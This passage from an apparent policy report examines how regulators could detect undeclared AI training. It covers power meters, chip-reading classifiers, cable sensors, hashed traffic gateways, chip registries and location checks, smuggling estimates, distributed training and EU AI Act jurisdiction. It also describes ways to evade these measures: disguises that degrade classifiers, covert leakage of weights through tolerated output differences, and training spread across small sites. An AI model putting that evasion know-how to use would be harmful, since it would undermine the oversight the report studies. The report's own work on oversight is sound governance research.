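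Classifiers can also mistake other lawful work with a regular rhythm for training. In a further test, three more elaborate classifiers labelled five kinds of non-training activity as training at least 97% of the time, including a scientific program with a repeating cycle and a service that received requests at regular intervals. The 1% false-alarm rate would not apply to a site that did such work, which might trigger an alarm almost constantly. An inspector would need to know about these activities in advance or have another way to check them.

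The rhythm also does not reveal how large a model is, so the method would detect fine-tuning and the training of small models, which a site may be allowed to do. It is therefore best suited to a data centre that has declared no large-scale training. An alarm would mean little at a developer's main training site, because the developer is already known to train models there.

The meter would be fairly simple to install. The inspector would own it, seal it against tampering and attach it to the supply cable of an existing site. Some operators may install batteries to smooth their power demand and protect the grid, in which case the meter would have to go between the batteries and the chips. The meter would record nothing about code, data or users, but its readings could show a competitor when a developer started and stopped training.

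### Readings from inside the chips

A cloud provider can take more detailed readings from the chips themselves. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine such readings, taken once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data entering and leaving the chip. Nvidia's chips have reported these figures for about a decade, so a provider needs only software to collect them.

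The classifier divides the readings into 30-second periods. It first separates AI from other work, partly by how much power and memory the work uses. If the work is AI, the classifier then uses changes in the readings over time to detect training. This second step doesn't use absolute levels, so a developer can't hide training simply by using less power.

The pattern over time matters because other work can be as demanding as training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip. Of these, 101 fell within the range for training on a common measure of how intensively a program calculates.

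Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings, about 117 chip-hours in total, on nine models of real Nvidia chips. Training accounted for 867 recordings, including 421 in which it was disguised. Another 352 came from AI models answering questions or processing images and sound, and the rest from activities such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier was at least 99.4% accurate when tested on undisguised work from a chip model it had not been trained on.

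They then spent five rounds inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. The original version caught none of the training under one disguise and 6% under another. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had examples of. It also identified an average of 95.2% of the work under disguises it had not seen, except those designed with full knowledge of how it worked. Those cut its accuracy to 43–87%, so a regulator would have to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

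The classifier did better when training was spread over several chips. With up to eight chips, it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training, even when it had no examples of that disguise. The data that the chips exchange gives the classifier more evidence. Frontier runs use thousands of chips, so they may be harder to hide than the single-chip runs in most of these tests, but nobody has yet tested the classifier at that scale.

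The energy that training uses is also a reason to expect it to remain detectable. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as answering questions, and so about three times as much energy. A developer can spread this energy use out or reduce it by training less, but can't avoid it.

To check a data centre's owner with the classifier, Rahman and Tajdari would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, sign them so that nobody can replace them on the way to the inspector, and run only approved monitoring software. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They calculate that replacing 4 million of them, roughly the number Nvidia shipped for data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

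An independent meter would help detect some disguised workloads, because it picks up activity that the chip's own readings miss. For 49 of the workloads, Rahman and Tajdari also measured the whole computer's electricity use with a cheap smart plug. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer used 68–80 watts more than the chip's readings showed. Some disguises raised this difference to 180–230 watts by making the rest of the computer work harder.

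### Sensors on the power cables

An inspector who doesn't trust the chips could put a sensor around their power cables instead. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200 chip, taking 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 AI models training and answering questions, and made another 680 recordings of disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that their classifier was 97% accurate on types of model that were new to it. The disguises slowed training or displaced other work, reducing the chip's output by 28–69%.

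Kimpson used the same kind of sensor, but recorded the work that an operator had declared and taught the software to flag anything else, rather than to recognise training. An inspector using this method would not have to predict how a developer might disguise its training. To avoid being flagged, the developer would have to make its training resemble the particular jobs that the operator had declared, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

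Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings on a single H200. The software examined five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches looked unfamiliar. It caught all 188 short episodes of training he had hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The model he used had only 168 million weights, and he did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it.

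This approach depends on a complete and honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recording, the software raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would quickly notice the mistake. Other errors were harder to notice because the software uses one set of recordings to learn what normal work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When only the second set included idle periods, the software missed all 188 episodes but seemed to be working perfectly because it raised no false alarms.

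An inspector could find that fault by running a known training job, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training. But if some training gets into the reference recordings, the monitor can pass this test by detecting ordinary training and still miss disguised training. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips while making the recordings, and repeat the process whenever the operator introduced a new service.

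A sensor on every chip would require far more equipment than one meter for the site and could reveal more about lawful work. Researchers cited by Kimpson and colleagues had worked out an AI model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. Developers would want a guarantee that raw readings stayed in the data centre and inspectors received only the alarms.

### Recording network traffic

An inspector could also check what enters and leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway through which all of a site's traffic would pass. It relies on hashes, short codes calculated from data. Anyone with the data can calculate the hash again, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data, and changing even one character produces a different hash. The procedure has five steps:

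1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message that could carry hidden information and sends the messages on at fixed intervals.
2. It calculates hashes of the contents.
3. It sends only the hashes to the inspector, and both sides record the time.
4. The operator stores the contents.
5. Later, the inspector selects some hashes and asks the operator to submit the data behind them to a secure facility. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, then repeat the declared work to see whether the same inputs produce the same outputs.

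Optical splitters, simple devices that divide a beam of light without processing it, give both the inspector and the operator a copy of the signals, so they don't have to trust the same computer chip. The operator can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes, and the inspector can confirm that the operator has not altered them.

The gateway is meant to catch an operator that tries to take the results of undeclared training out of the building, and would not detect the training directly. If the operator sent out the weights of an undeclared model, the inspector would have hashes for a large amount of data that could not be traced to any declared job. If it used the model to answer customers' questions instead, the answers should differ from those the inspector got by repeating the work with the declared model. An operator that trained a model and used it only inside the building might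 escape detection. Recording the traffic between servers would help to detect this, and Baker and colleagues propose sampling that traffic.

Some information could still leave unnoticed, because AI models don't always produce exactly the same answer when a computer repeats a calculation. The inspector has to tolerate small differences, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to:

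200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, an operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which the whole cluster is answering questions and the operator controls all the answers. Less data would leak if operators had to use software that gives exactly repeatable answers. DeepSeek has published such software for one of its large models, apparently with little loss of speed.

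The inspector would see very little of the lawful work, but the operator would have to store all of it, including customers' conversations. Under the paper's assumptions, each token could take up about 200 bytes when sent to a user, so the same cluster could produce 80 gigabytes a second, or about 7 petabytes a day before compression. Cankaya and colleagues consider the cost of storage negligible compared with that of the data centre. Privacy may be a greater obstacle, because many services promise to delete conversations and EU law limits how long companies may keep personal data.

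The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built devices that perform some of the same functions at that higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. The system would need guards or cameras to ensure that no other connection left the building.

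### How many alarms would be real

As with ancestry tests and cloud monitoring, most alarms may be false if hidden training is rare. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so with a 1% false alarm rate per period, a site with no hidden training would cause about three false alarms a day. Inspectors monitoring 100 such sites would have to deal with nearly 300 a day. The figure for combined records is therefore more relevant to a regulator than the 96% for a single record.

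If inspectors restarted the combined test each day, each innocent site would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day. Suppose they monitored 100 innocent sites for 100 days, or 10,000 site-days, and that there were also ten hidden runs using the strongest disguise, each watched for a day. They would expect about nine correct alarms (10 × 0.87) and ten false ones (10,000 × 0.001). The proportion of real alarms depends heavily on how common hidden training is:

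| Hidden runs per 10,000 innocent site-days | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

Even in the last row, ten false alarms in 100 days are few enough that a regulator could question each operator, but it could not treat an alarm as proof of a violation.

Sensors on individual chips would need a much lower false-alarm rate. Kimpson's one false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data for a reliable estimate, but at that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips with a sensor on each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could instead monitor a sample of chips and respond only when many sensors raised alarms together, since a large training run would affect thousands of chips at the same time.

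Inspectors could also wait for a second alarm from the same site before acting. If false alarms were independent, an innocent site would have about a 3% chance of at least one alarm in 30 days, but only a 0.04% chance of two or more. Waiting would filter out most alarms caused by random fluctuations, but not those caused by lawful work with a regular rhythm, which would recur every day. It also wouldn't help with the disguised runs that the test can't detect however long it continues.

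A different kind of measurement would be a better second check. Suppose inspectors examined the chip readings after each alarm in the middle row of the table, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier matched its overall results, detecting 98.9% of training with a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. The inspectors would confirm 8.6 of the 8.7 correct alarms and only 0.3 of the ten false ones. These figures assume that the two methods make unrelated mistakes and that nobody has tampered with the readings. If the developer knew how the classifier worked and reduced its detection rate to 43%, inspectors would wrongly dismiss more than half of the correct alarms and detect only 3.7 of the ten hidden runs.

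## Undeclared data centres and training spread over many sites

Meters and sensors work only at data centres that inspectors know about. To find others, officials can look for the sites themselves, which need land, electricity and cooling, or trace chips from the factory to their destination. Searching for sites works best when a developer gathers thousands of chips in one place, and much less well when it spreads a training run over many small sites, which new training methods have made easier.

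### Ten methods and the access they require

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways in which states could detect forbidden training runs or data centres. They group the methods by the access each requires:

| Access required | Method | Precedent in another field |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Satellite and heat-sensing images | Nuclear inspectors use satellite images to plan visits |
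| None from the suspected state | Reports from insiders | US rewards for reporting securities fraud |
| None from the suspected state | Monitoring of energy use | Economists compare China's energy use with its reported growth |
| None from the suspected state | Customs data | US checks on exported weapons |
| None from the suspected state | Financial intelligence | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
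| Permission to enter | Inspections of data centres | US and Russian inspections of nuclear forces |
| Permission to enter | Inspections of chip factories | Inspections of chemical plants |
| Permission to enter | Inspections of AI developers | Inspections of nuclear facilities |
| Agreement on how companies make chips | Tracking of chip locations | Tracking of nuclear material and medicines |
| Agreement on how companies make chips | Chips that report forbidden uses | Nvidia graphics chips that detect cryptocurrency mining |

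This grouping assumes that one state is checking on another. A regulator has an easier task within its own country, because the legislature can require companies to admit inspectors and require electricity suppliers to hand over records. The regulator's main difficulty is knowing where to send the inspectors, and for that it depends mostly on methods that need no access.

Those methods can reveal a large facility but usually not what its chips are doing. Each method also misses some facilities. Customs data don't cover chips made within the country, and satellites may miss a data centre built underground. Wasil and colleagues therefore favour combining them. A data centre that uses domestic chips might still be detected through its power use, and an underground one through its chip purchases.

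Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from the University of Oxford, consider which agreements states could check today and which would take years of preparation:

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
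| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

On this assessment, nobody could yet verify a treaty that required states to declare every large training run, because it would regulate computing in data centres. One way to make it verifiable would be to install purpose-built monitoring equipment in data centres and set up a jointly checked facility that could examine sensitive records without revealing them. The five years would start when governments began serious work on this, so the table is not a forecast for 2030.

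### Looking for the site

The largest AI data centres are too big to hide. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing equipment at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November. The next largest sites were Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

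Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It then studies satellite images, building permits and sometimes pictures from drones or heat-sensing cameras. If it knows the number and type of chips at a site, it estimates the site's power needs by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs. Otherwise it often works from the cooling equipment visible outside, which is less reliable. About 80% of the time, its power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For the New Carlisle site, that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts.

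Satellites can also observe sites in countries that would not admit an inspector. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* is an open database that relies on satellite images and permits, and it appears alongside a November 2026 report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger in China. But companies had announced many of the sites Epoch AI tracks, so its success in measuring them is weak evidence that it could find a site its owner wanted to hide.

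The ranking mostly covers data centres that will need at least 100 megawatts when complete. Smaller ones are a bigger problem because, Epoch AI warns, they are harder to find, and they can still be large enough to matter for registration. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt site could run about 77,000 of the chips in the earlier examples and reach New York's threshold in 38 days. On the same assumption, the cluster of 10,000 chips that could reach the EU threshold in 29 days would draw only 13 megawatts, less than 2% of San Diego's average power use.

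Officials would probably find a site of that size more easily through electricity contracts than with satellites, because a supplier has to know about any customer that needs 13 megawatts. However, many factories and ordinary data centres use as much, so officials would have to rule out many innocent customers. Heat-sensing images could help them choose which sites to visit. Wasil and colleagues consider these images especially promising because the heat from thousands of chips is hard to mask, even when the building is hidden.

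A large purchase of chips may be easier to notice than the data centre that houses them. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million, which a bank, a customs office or the seller might question.

### Why researchers prefer to track chips

Developers need data, algorithms and specialised chips to train a model. Harack and colleagues argue that the chips are the easiest of these to control because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. Developers also can't easily replace the chips with ordinary processors, which are far slower at this work.

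Officials can count chips at the factory as well. Few companies can make advanced chips, and those that do depend on specialised machines from the Dutch company ASML. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its number of machines or even its floor area. Officials would then know how many chips they had to account for. They have no such total when they search for data centres, so they could never be sure they had found them all.

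A registry of chips would have to be nearly complete to rule out a hidden training run. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. If officials had accounted for 99.9% of that, the missing chips would equal 22,000 H100s. A training run using all of them could reach the EU threshold in about two weeks, although they would probably belong to many owners.

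Chips are also hard to follow after they leave the factory. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale gives someone a chance to divert it. Most American-designed AI chips sold abroad are also made abroad, outside the direct reach of US police.

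The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from companies and visits to foreign buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

### How location checks work

A registry can record who should have a chip, and a location check can test whether it is where the owner says it is. The most promising type measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

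1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time the exchange took.
4. It calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The calculation is:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, v is the maximum signal speed and t is the round-trip time. Light travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond through optical fibre and 300 through empty space. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's answer after four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, even if the signal travelled as fast as light in empty space. It can't be in China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away.

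A quick reply to a server shows that a chip is near that server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. A slow connection can delay a nearby chip's reply, so a slow reply proves little. Inspectors can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, or use several servers to narrow down where the chip is.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that companies could probably add location verification to chips through software alone, at fairly low cost. However, if someone with physical access to a chip extracted its secret key, another device could respond to the location check in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

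Researchers designed these checks for export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in. A regulator looking for an undeclared data centre at home needs to know which building the chip is in. A one-millisecond error in the round-trip time corresponds to about 100 kilometres, so a distant server might place a chip in northern France but not at a particular address. Officials could solve this by putting a trusted server inside every declared data centre and requiring the chips there to respond almost instantly. They could then question the owner of any registered chip that did not respond from a declared site.

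Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways to check a chip's location: visits by inspectors, sending chips in by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged that only visits and timed messages, a form of geolocation, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their simulations of more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and smuggling rates, visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timed messages and would use visits to follow up suspicious results.

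Nvidia has software that uses the delay in a chip's messages to estimate which country it is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. But Nvidia describes its monitoring service as "opt-in" and leaves customers to install it, so owners who want to hide their chips can decline.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that negotiators were considering in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, would require some kind of check on exported chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have a year to require a checking mechanism, which could be timed messages or "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before inspectors arrived.

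The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has no written confirmation of this, but Nvidia's optional software suggests that at least the basic technique works. The bill covers only exported chips, so it would not help find hidden sites within the United States.

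### Evidence from smuggled chips

US export controls are the best available test of how well officials can track chips that someone is trying to hide. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. The smuggling shows that officials can lose track of hardware they are trying to control, though it is not evidence of unreported training runs.

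Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power there. If only 1% of these chips worked together, they could reach the EU threshold in about six weeks. The estimate combines two calculations:

| Starting point | Middle estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Indictments and news reports about diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
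| Number of illicit sellers in China and their likely sales | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of diversion. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, earlier estimated 452,000. That is within Epoch AI's range, but both estimates draw on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

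Trade statistics can show that chips are going missing without identifying the smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Some of the gap could come from differences in how the two countries classify goods. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study from C4ADS, which investigates illicit networks, traced 50 individual shipments worth $13.4 million from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The $3.2 billion gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures is about 240 times that amount. Kondi counted only chips named in the documents and says the results almost certainly understate the problem.

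The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, illustrates chip accounting. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Even if the other 50,000 were no faster than H100s, they could reach the EU threshold in six days. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's chips to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later realised that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of Megaspeed's chips, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang also testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling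 by Megaspeed (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is still investigating.

The hearing did not establish how many chips went to China. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls this the most important unanswered question. He adds that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies after Nvidia stopped selling to it. A manufacturer can refuse to supply a customer but has much less control over resales, and it may need the customer's permission to count the chips. A public registry could address both problems if the law required owners to report every transfer and gave officials the right to inspect.

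US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some AI chip shipments that they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A device can reveal a smuggling route, but only until someone separates it from the chips.

### Training without a large site

The links inside a data centre are thousands of times faster than a home internet connection, so sites that train a model together have to exchange far less data than chips in one building. Each site usually trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of the changes and combine them. The copies diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the computing.

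Researchers have also considered linking very large data centres. Sevilla and Troynikov, for example, described a network of 23 sites that would draw 10 gigawatts. Such a network could help a developer that can't get enough power in one place. However, a regulator could easily find such large sites by satellite, so small sites are the greater challenge.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* on 28 May 2026. Its author, Robi Rahman, simulated a developer that splits its hardware into clusters no faster than 16 H100s, the limit in the strictest proposal for monitoring hardware. A single cluster of that size would take about 50 years to reach the EU threshold, but Rahman found that many of them together could pass every existing or proposed compute threshold:

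| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule that uses this threshold | Cost of hardware | Ordinary training that would give an equally good model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban on larger runs proposed by other MIRI researchers | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU notification | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | New York and California | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column shows how much quality a developer would lose at the higher thresholds. Robi Rahman estimates it with two factors:

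useful compute = operations performed × η × χ

Here η accounts for the compute wasted by training at separate sites, and χ for the compute wasted when a model is the wrong size for the amount of training. Small clusters have little memory, so they tend to hold a model that is too small and train it for too long. The compute in the table's first column already allows for η. At the EU threshold, η is about 0.37 and χ about 0.63, so less than a quarter of the operations would be useful. At New York's threshold, about 8% would be. Rahman notes that these figures somewhat overstate the loss, because developers often choose to train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to use.

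Operations count under the law whether or not they are useful, so a developer that spread its training over many sites would have to notify the Commission earlier in its training. To match 10^25 FLOP of training at a single site, its chips would have to perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The costs also assume that the developer is willing to train for about two years. Rahman takes this limit from a formula for the longest run worth doing:

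T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is the time in years, and the other terms are the annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending on AI. If these rates are high, a competitor that starts later with better equipment will finish with a better model. Rahman's figure of two years applies if a treaty has greatly slowed progress. At today's rates, the same formula gives about four and a half months. To finish in that time, a developer would need more than five times as many chips, which would raise the cost of a run at the EU threshold from $31 million to at least $165 million. A developer with fewer chips could still pass the threshold, but competitors might have better models by the time the run finished.

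The largest openly documented run of this kind in Rahman's paper produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights. Its developers trained it over the internet using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one twentieth of the EU threshold and one two-hundredth of New York's. The model matched the quality of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 with much less training data, and in several respects the run went better than Rahman had assumed.

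This makes a run of 10^25 FLOP plausible, but nobody has publicly demonstrated one. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments using models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger. He considers the general conclusion robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, though a shortage of it may be a serious constraint at that scale.

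### What could stop spread-out training

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against companies and other private groups, and against states:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
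| Rewards and protection for insiders who report | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters with large memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they follow from how this kind of training works. It needs little internet traffic, most of which is encrypted, so monitoring the network would reveal little. It also needs more chips and more staff than training at one site, so there are more chips that a registry could track and more people who could report the run. Inspectors who find one site may find evidence of others there. But they would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time, because a well-designed run can continue after losing some of them.

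Chip makers could go further and build in limits on use. A chip might stop working unless its licence is regularly renewed, or might exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. Current chips don't have these features, and manufacturers can't add them to many of the chips already in use. A developer could also mix older, untracked chips with new ones, so tracking would become effective only gradually.

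Registering clusters could begin sooner. The 2023 US order required companies to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had very fast internal links. The example cluster of 10,000 chips has a peak speed of 10^19 operations a second, so it would have been exempt. MIRI's proposed ban on large runs would set the limit at the speed of 16 H100s, about 6,000 times lower than the order's.

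Both rules are based only on speed, which determines how quickly a cluster can train a model. Memory determines how large a model it can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman would require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes). One later passage in the paper gives 4,000 gigabytes, which would make the rule much weaker. He calculates that adding the memory limit would force a developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly half.

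A standard server with eight AI chips has 640 gigabytes of memory and would not have to be registered. But many universities and smaller companies own more than 16 such chips, so a hardware register would have far more entries than a register of frontier models. It would also contain the locations and inventories that McKernon and colleagues advised regulators not to collect. Officials could reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the hardware register separate and confidential.

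### Why the assessments differ

Seferis and Fist, who studied split training runs at cloud providers, are more optimistic about detection than Rahman. Their assumptions differ in four ways:

| Assumption | Seferis and Fist | Robi Rahman |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the chips | Fewer than ten large providers | The developer, at many small sites |
| Data exchanged between sites | Regular and conspicuous | Small enough to blend in with other traffic |
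| Longest worthwhile run | About 18 months | About two years |
| Records available to officials | Detailed logs of each customer's work | None, unless officials find the sites or track the chips |

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who has the chips. A cloud provider that logs every connection might easily notice a regular exchange of data between two clusters, but an internet company that carries the same data, encrypted and mixed with the traffic of millions of households, probably would not. Both assessments could therefore be right about the cases they cover.

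Harack and colleagues make even more pessimistic assumptions about the technology, namely that developers will be able to spread training over many data centres with almost no loss of efficiency and that algorithms may improve quickly. They still expect states to be able to verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, because they also assume that governments will cooperate and invest in monitoring equipment, including at small sites. Robi Rahman considers existing technical measures insufficient but thinks that combining chip tracking, insiders' reports, inspections and intelligence could make spread-out training detectable again.

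How serious the problem is depends heavily on the threshold. A private company would find it very hard to buy $3.8 billion of hardware and install it at thousands of sites unnoticed, so secret training at New York's threshold is mainly a concern about national governments. But many companies could afford the $31 million or $165 million needed to reach the EU's threshold.

Rahman estimates that a training run at the EU threshold costs about three times as much when spread over sites linked by ordinary internet connections as it does at one site, which would add roughly $20 million. Few companies would pay that just to avoid notifying the Commission, but some might pay it to escape a ban or a limit on training.

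## Developers, computers and users in different jurisdictions

Many AI projects span several countries, and the law treats the developer, the chips, the weights and the users separately. A developer can openly rent a data centre in another country, where its home regulator has no power to demand the operator's records.

### One model in four countries

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a language model on 50,000 rented chips in Malaysia. If the chips are the same as those in the earlier examples, the run passes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the sixth day. It ends after about 69 days at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also above New York's threshold. The company had revenues of $600 million last year. In 2027 it uploads the weights to a hosting site in New York, and a German firm downloads them and builds them into a product. Assume that neither Singapore nor Malaysia requires anyone to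 register models.

| Part of the project | Place | Who may demand registration there | Who has direct power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Singapore | Nobody | Singapore, over the developer |
| Data centre | Malaysia | Nobody | Malaysia, over the operator |
| Hosting site | New York | New York, from the developer | New York, over the site |
| Users | Germany | The European Commission, from the developer | Germany and the EU, over the German firm |

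The two governments with direct power over the developer and the computers have no registration law. Two other governments do, but they have direct power only over the hosting site and the German firm, neither of which trained the model. Neither law's registration duty clearly applies during training, so for 69 days the data-centre operator may be the only outsider that knows a large run is under way.

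### The EU's reach over foreign developers

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is established. Recital 97 lists direct download as one way of placing a model on the market, and a free release can count if it is part of a commercial activity. So the Singapore company probably has to notify the Commission once it plans to let Europeans download the weights.

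The Act reaches further for AI systems than for models. It covers a foreign provider or user of a system whose output is used in the EU, even if nobody sells the system there. This rule does not mention general-purpose models. If a consultancy ran a general-purpose model in Singapore and sent the resulting reports to German clients, the Act could apply to the consultancy's system, but the model's developer would not have to notify the Commission for that reason alone.

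A developer can also try to exclude the EU in its licence. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's guidelines, if a developer first supplies its model to another company outside the EU, and that company then sells a system containing the model inside the EU, the developer normally remains the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded such use, the company selling the system becomes the provider.

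This prevents a model from reaching the EU with nobody responsible for it, but the new provider may know little about how the model was made. Suppose the Singapore company's licence excludes the EU and a Swiss firm sells an app containing the model in Germany anyway. The Swiss firm would have to tell the Commission how much compute was used in training, and would have to guess if the developer had not published the model's size and the amount of training data.

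### Authorised representatives

Article 54 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market, so that officials have someone to contact. The representative checks that the provider has written the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, supplies information when the AI Office makes a reasoned request and cooperates with the authorities. The AI Office can deal with the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, so the Singapore company would need a representative even though it gives the weights away.

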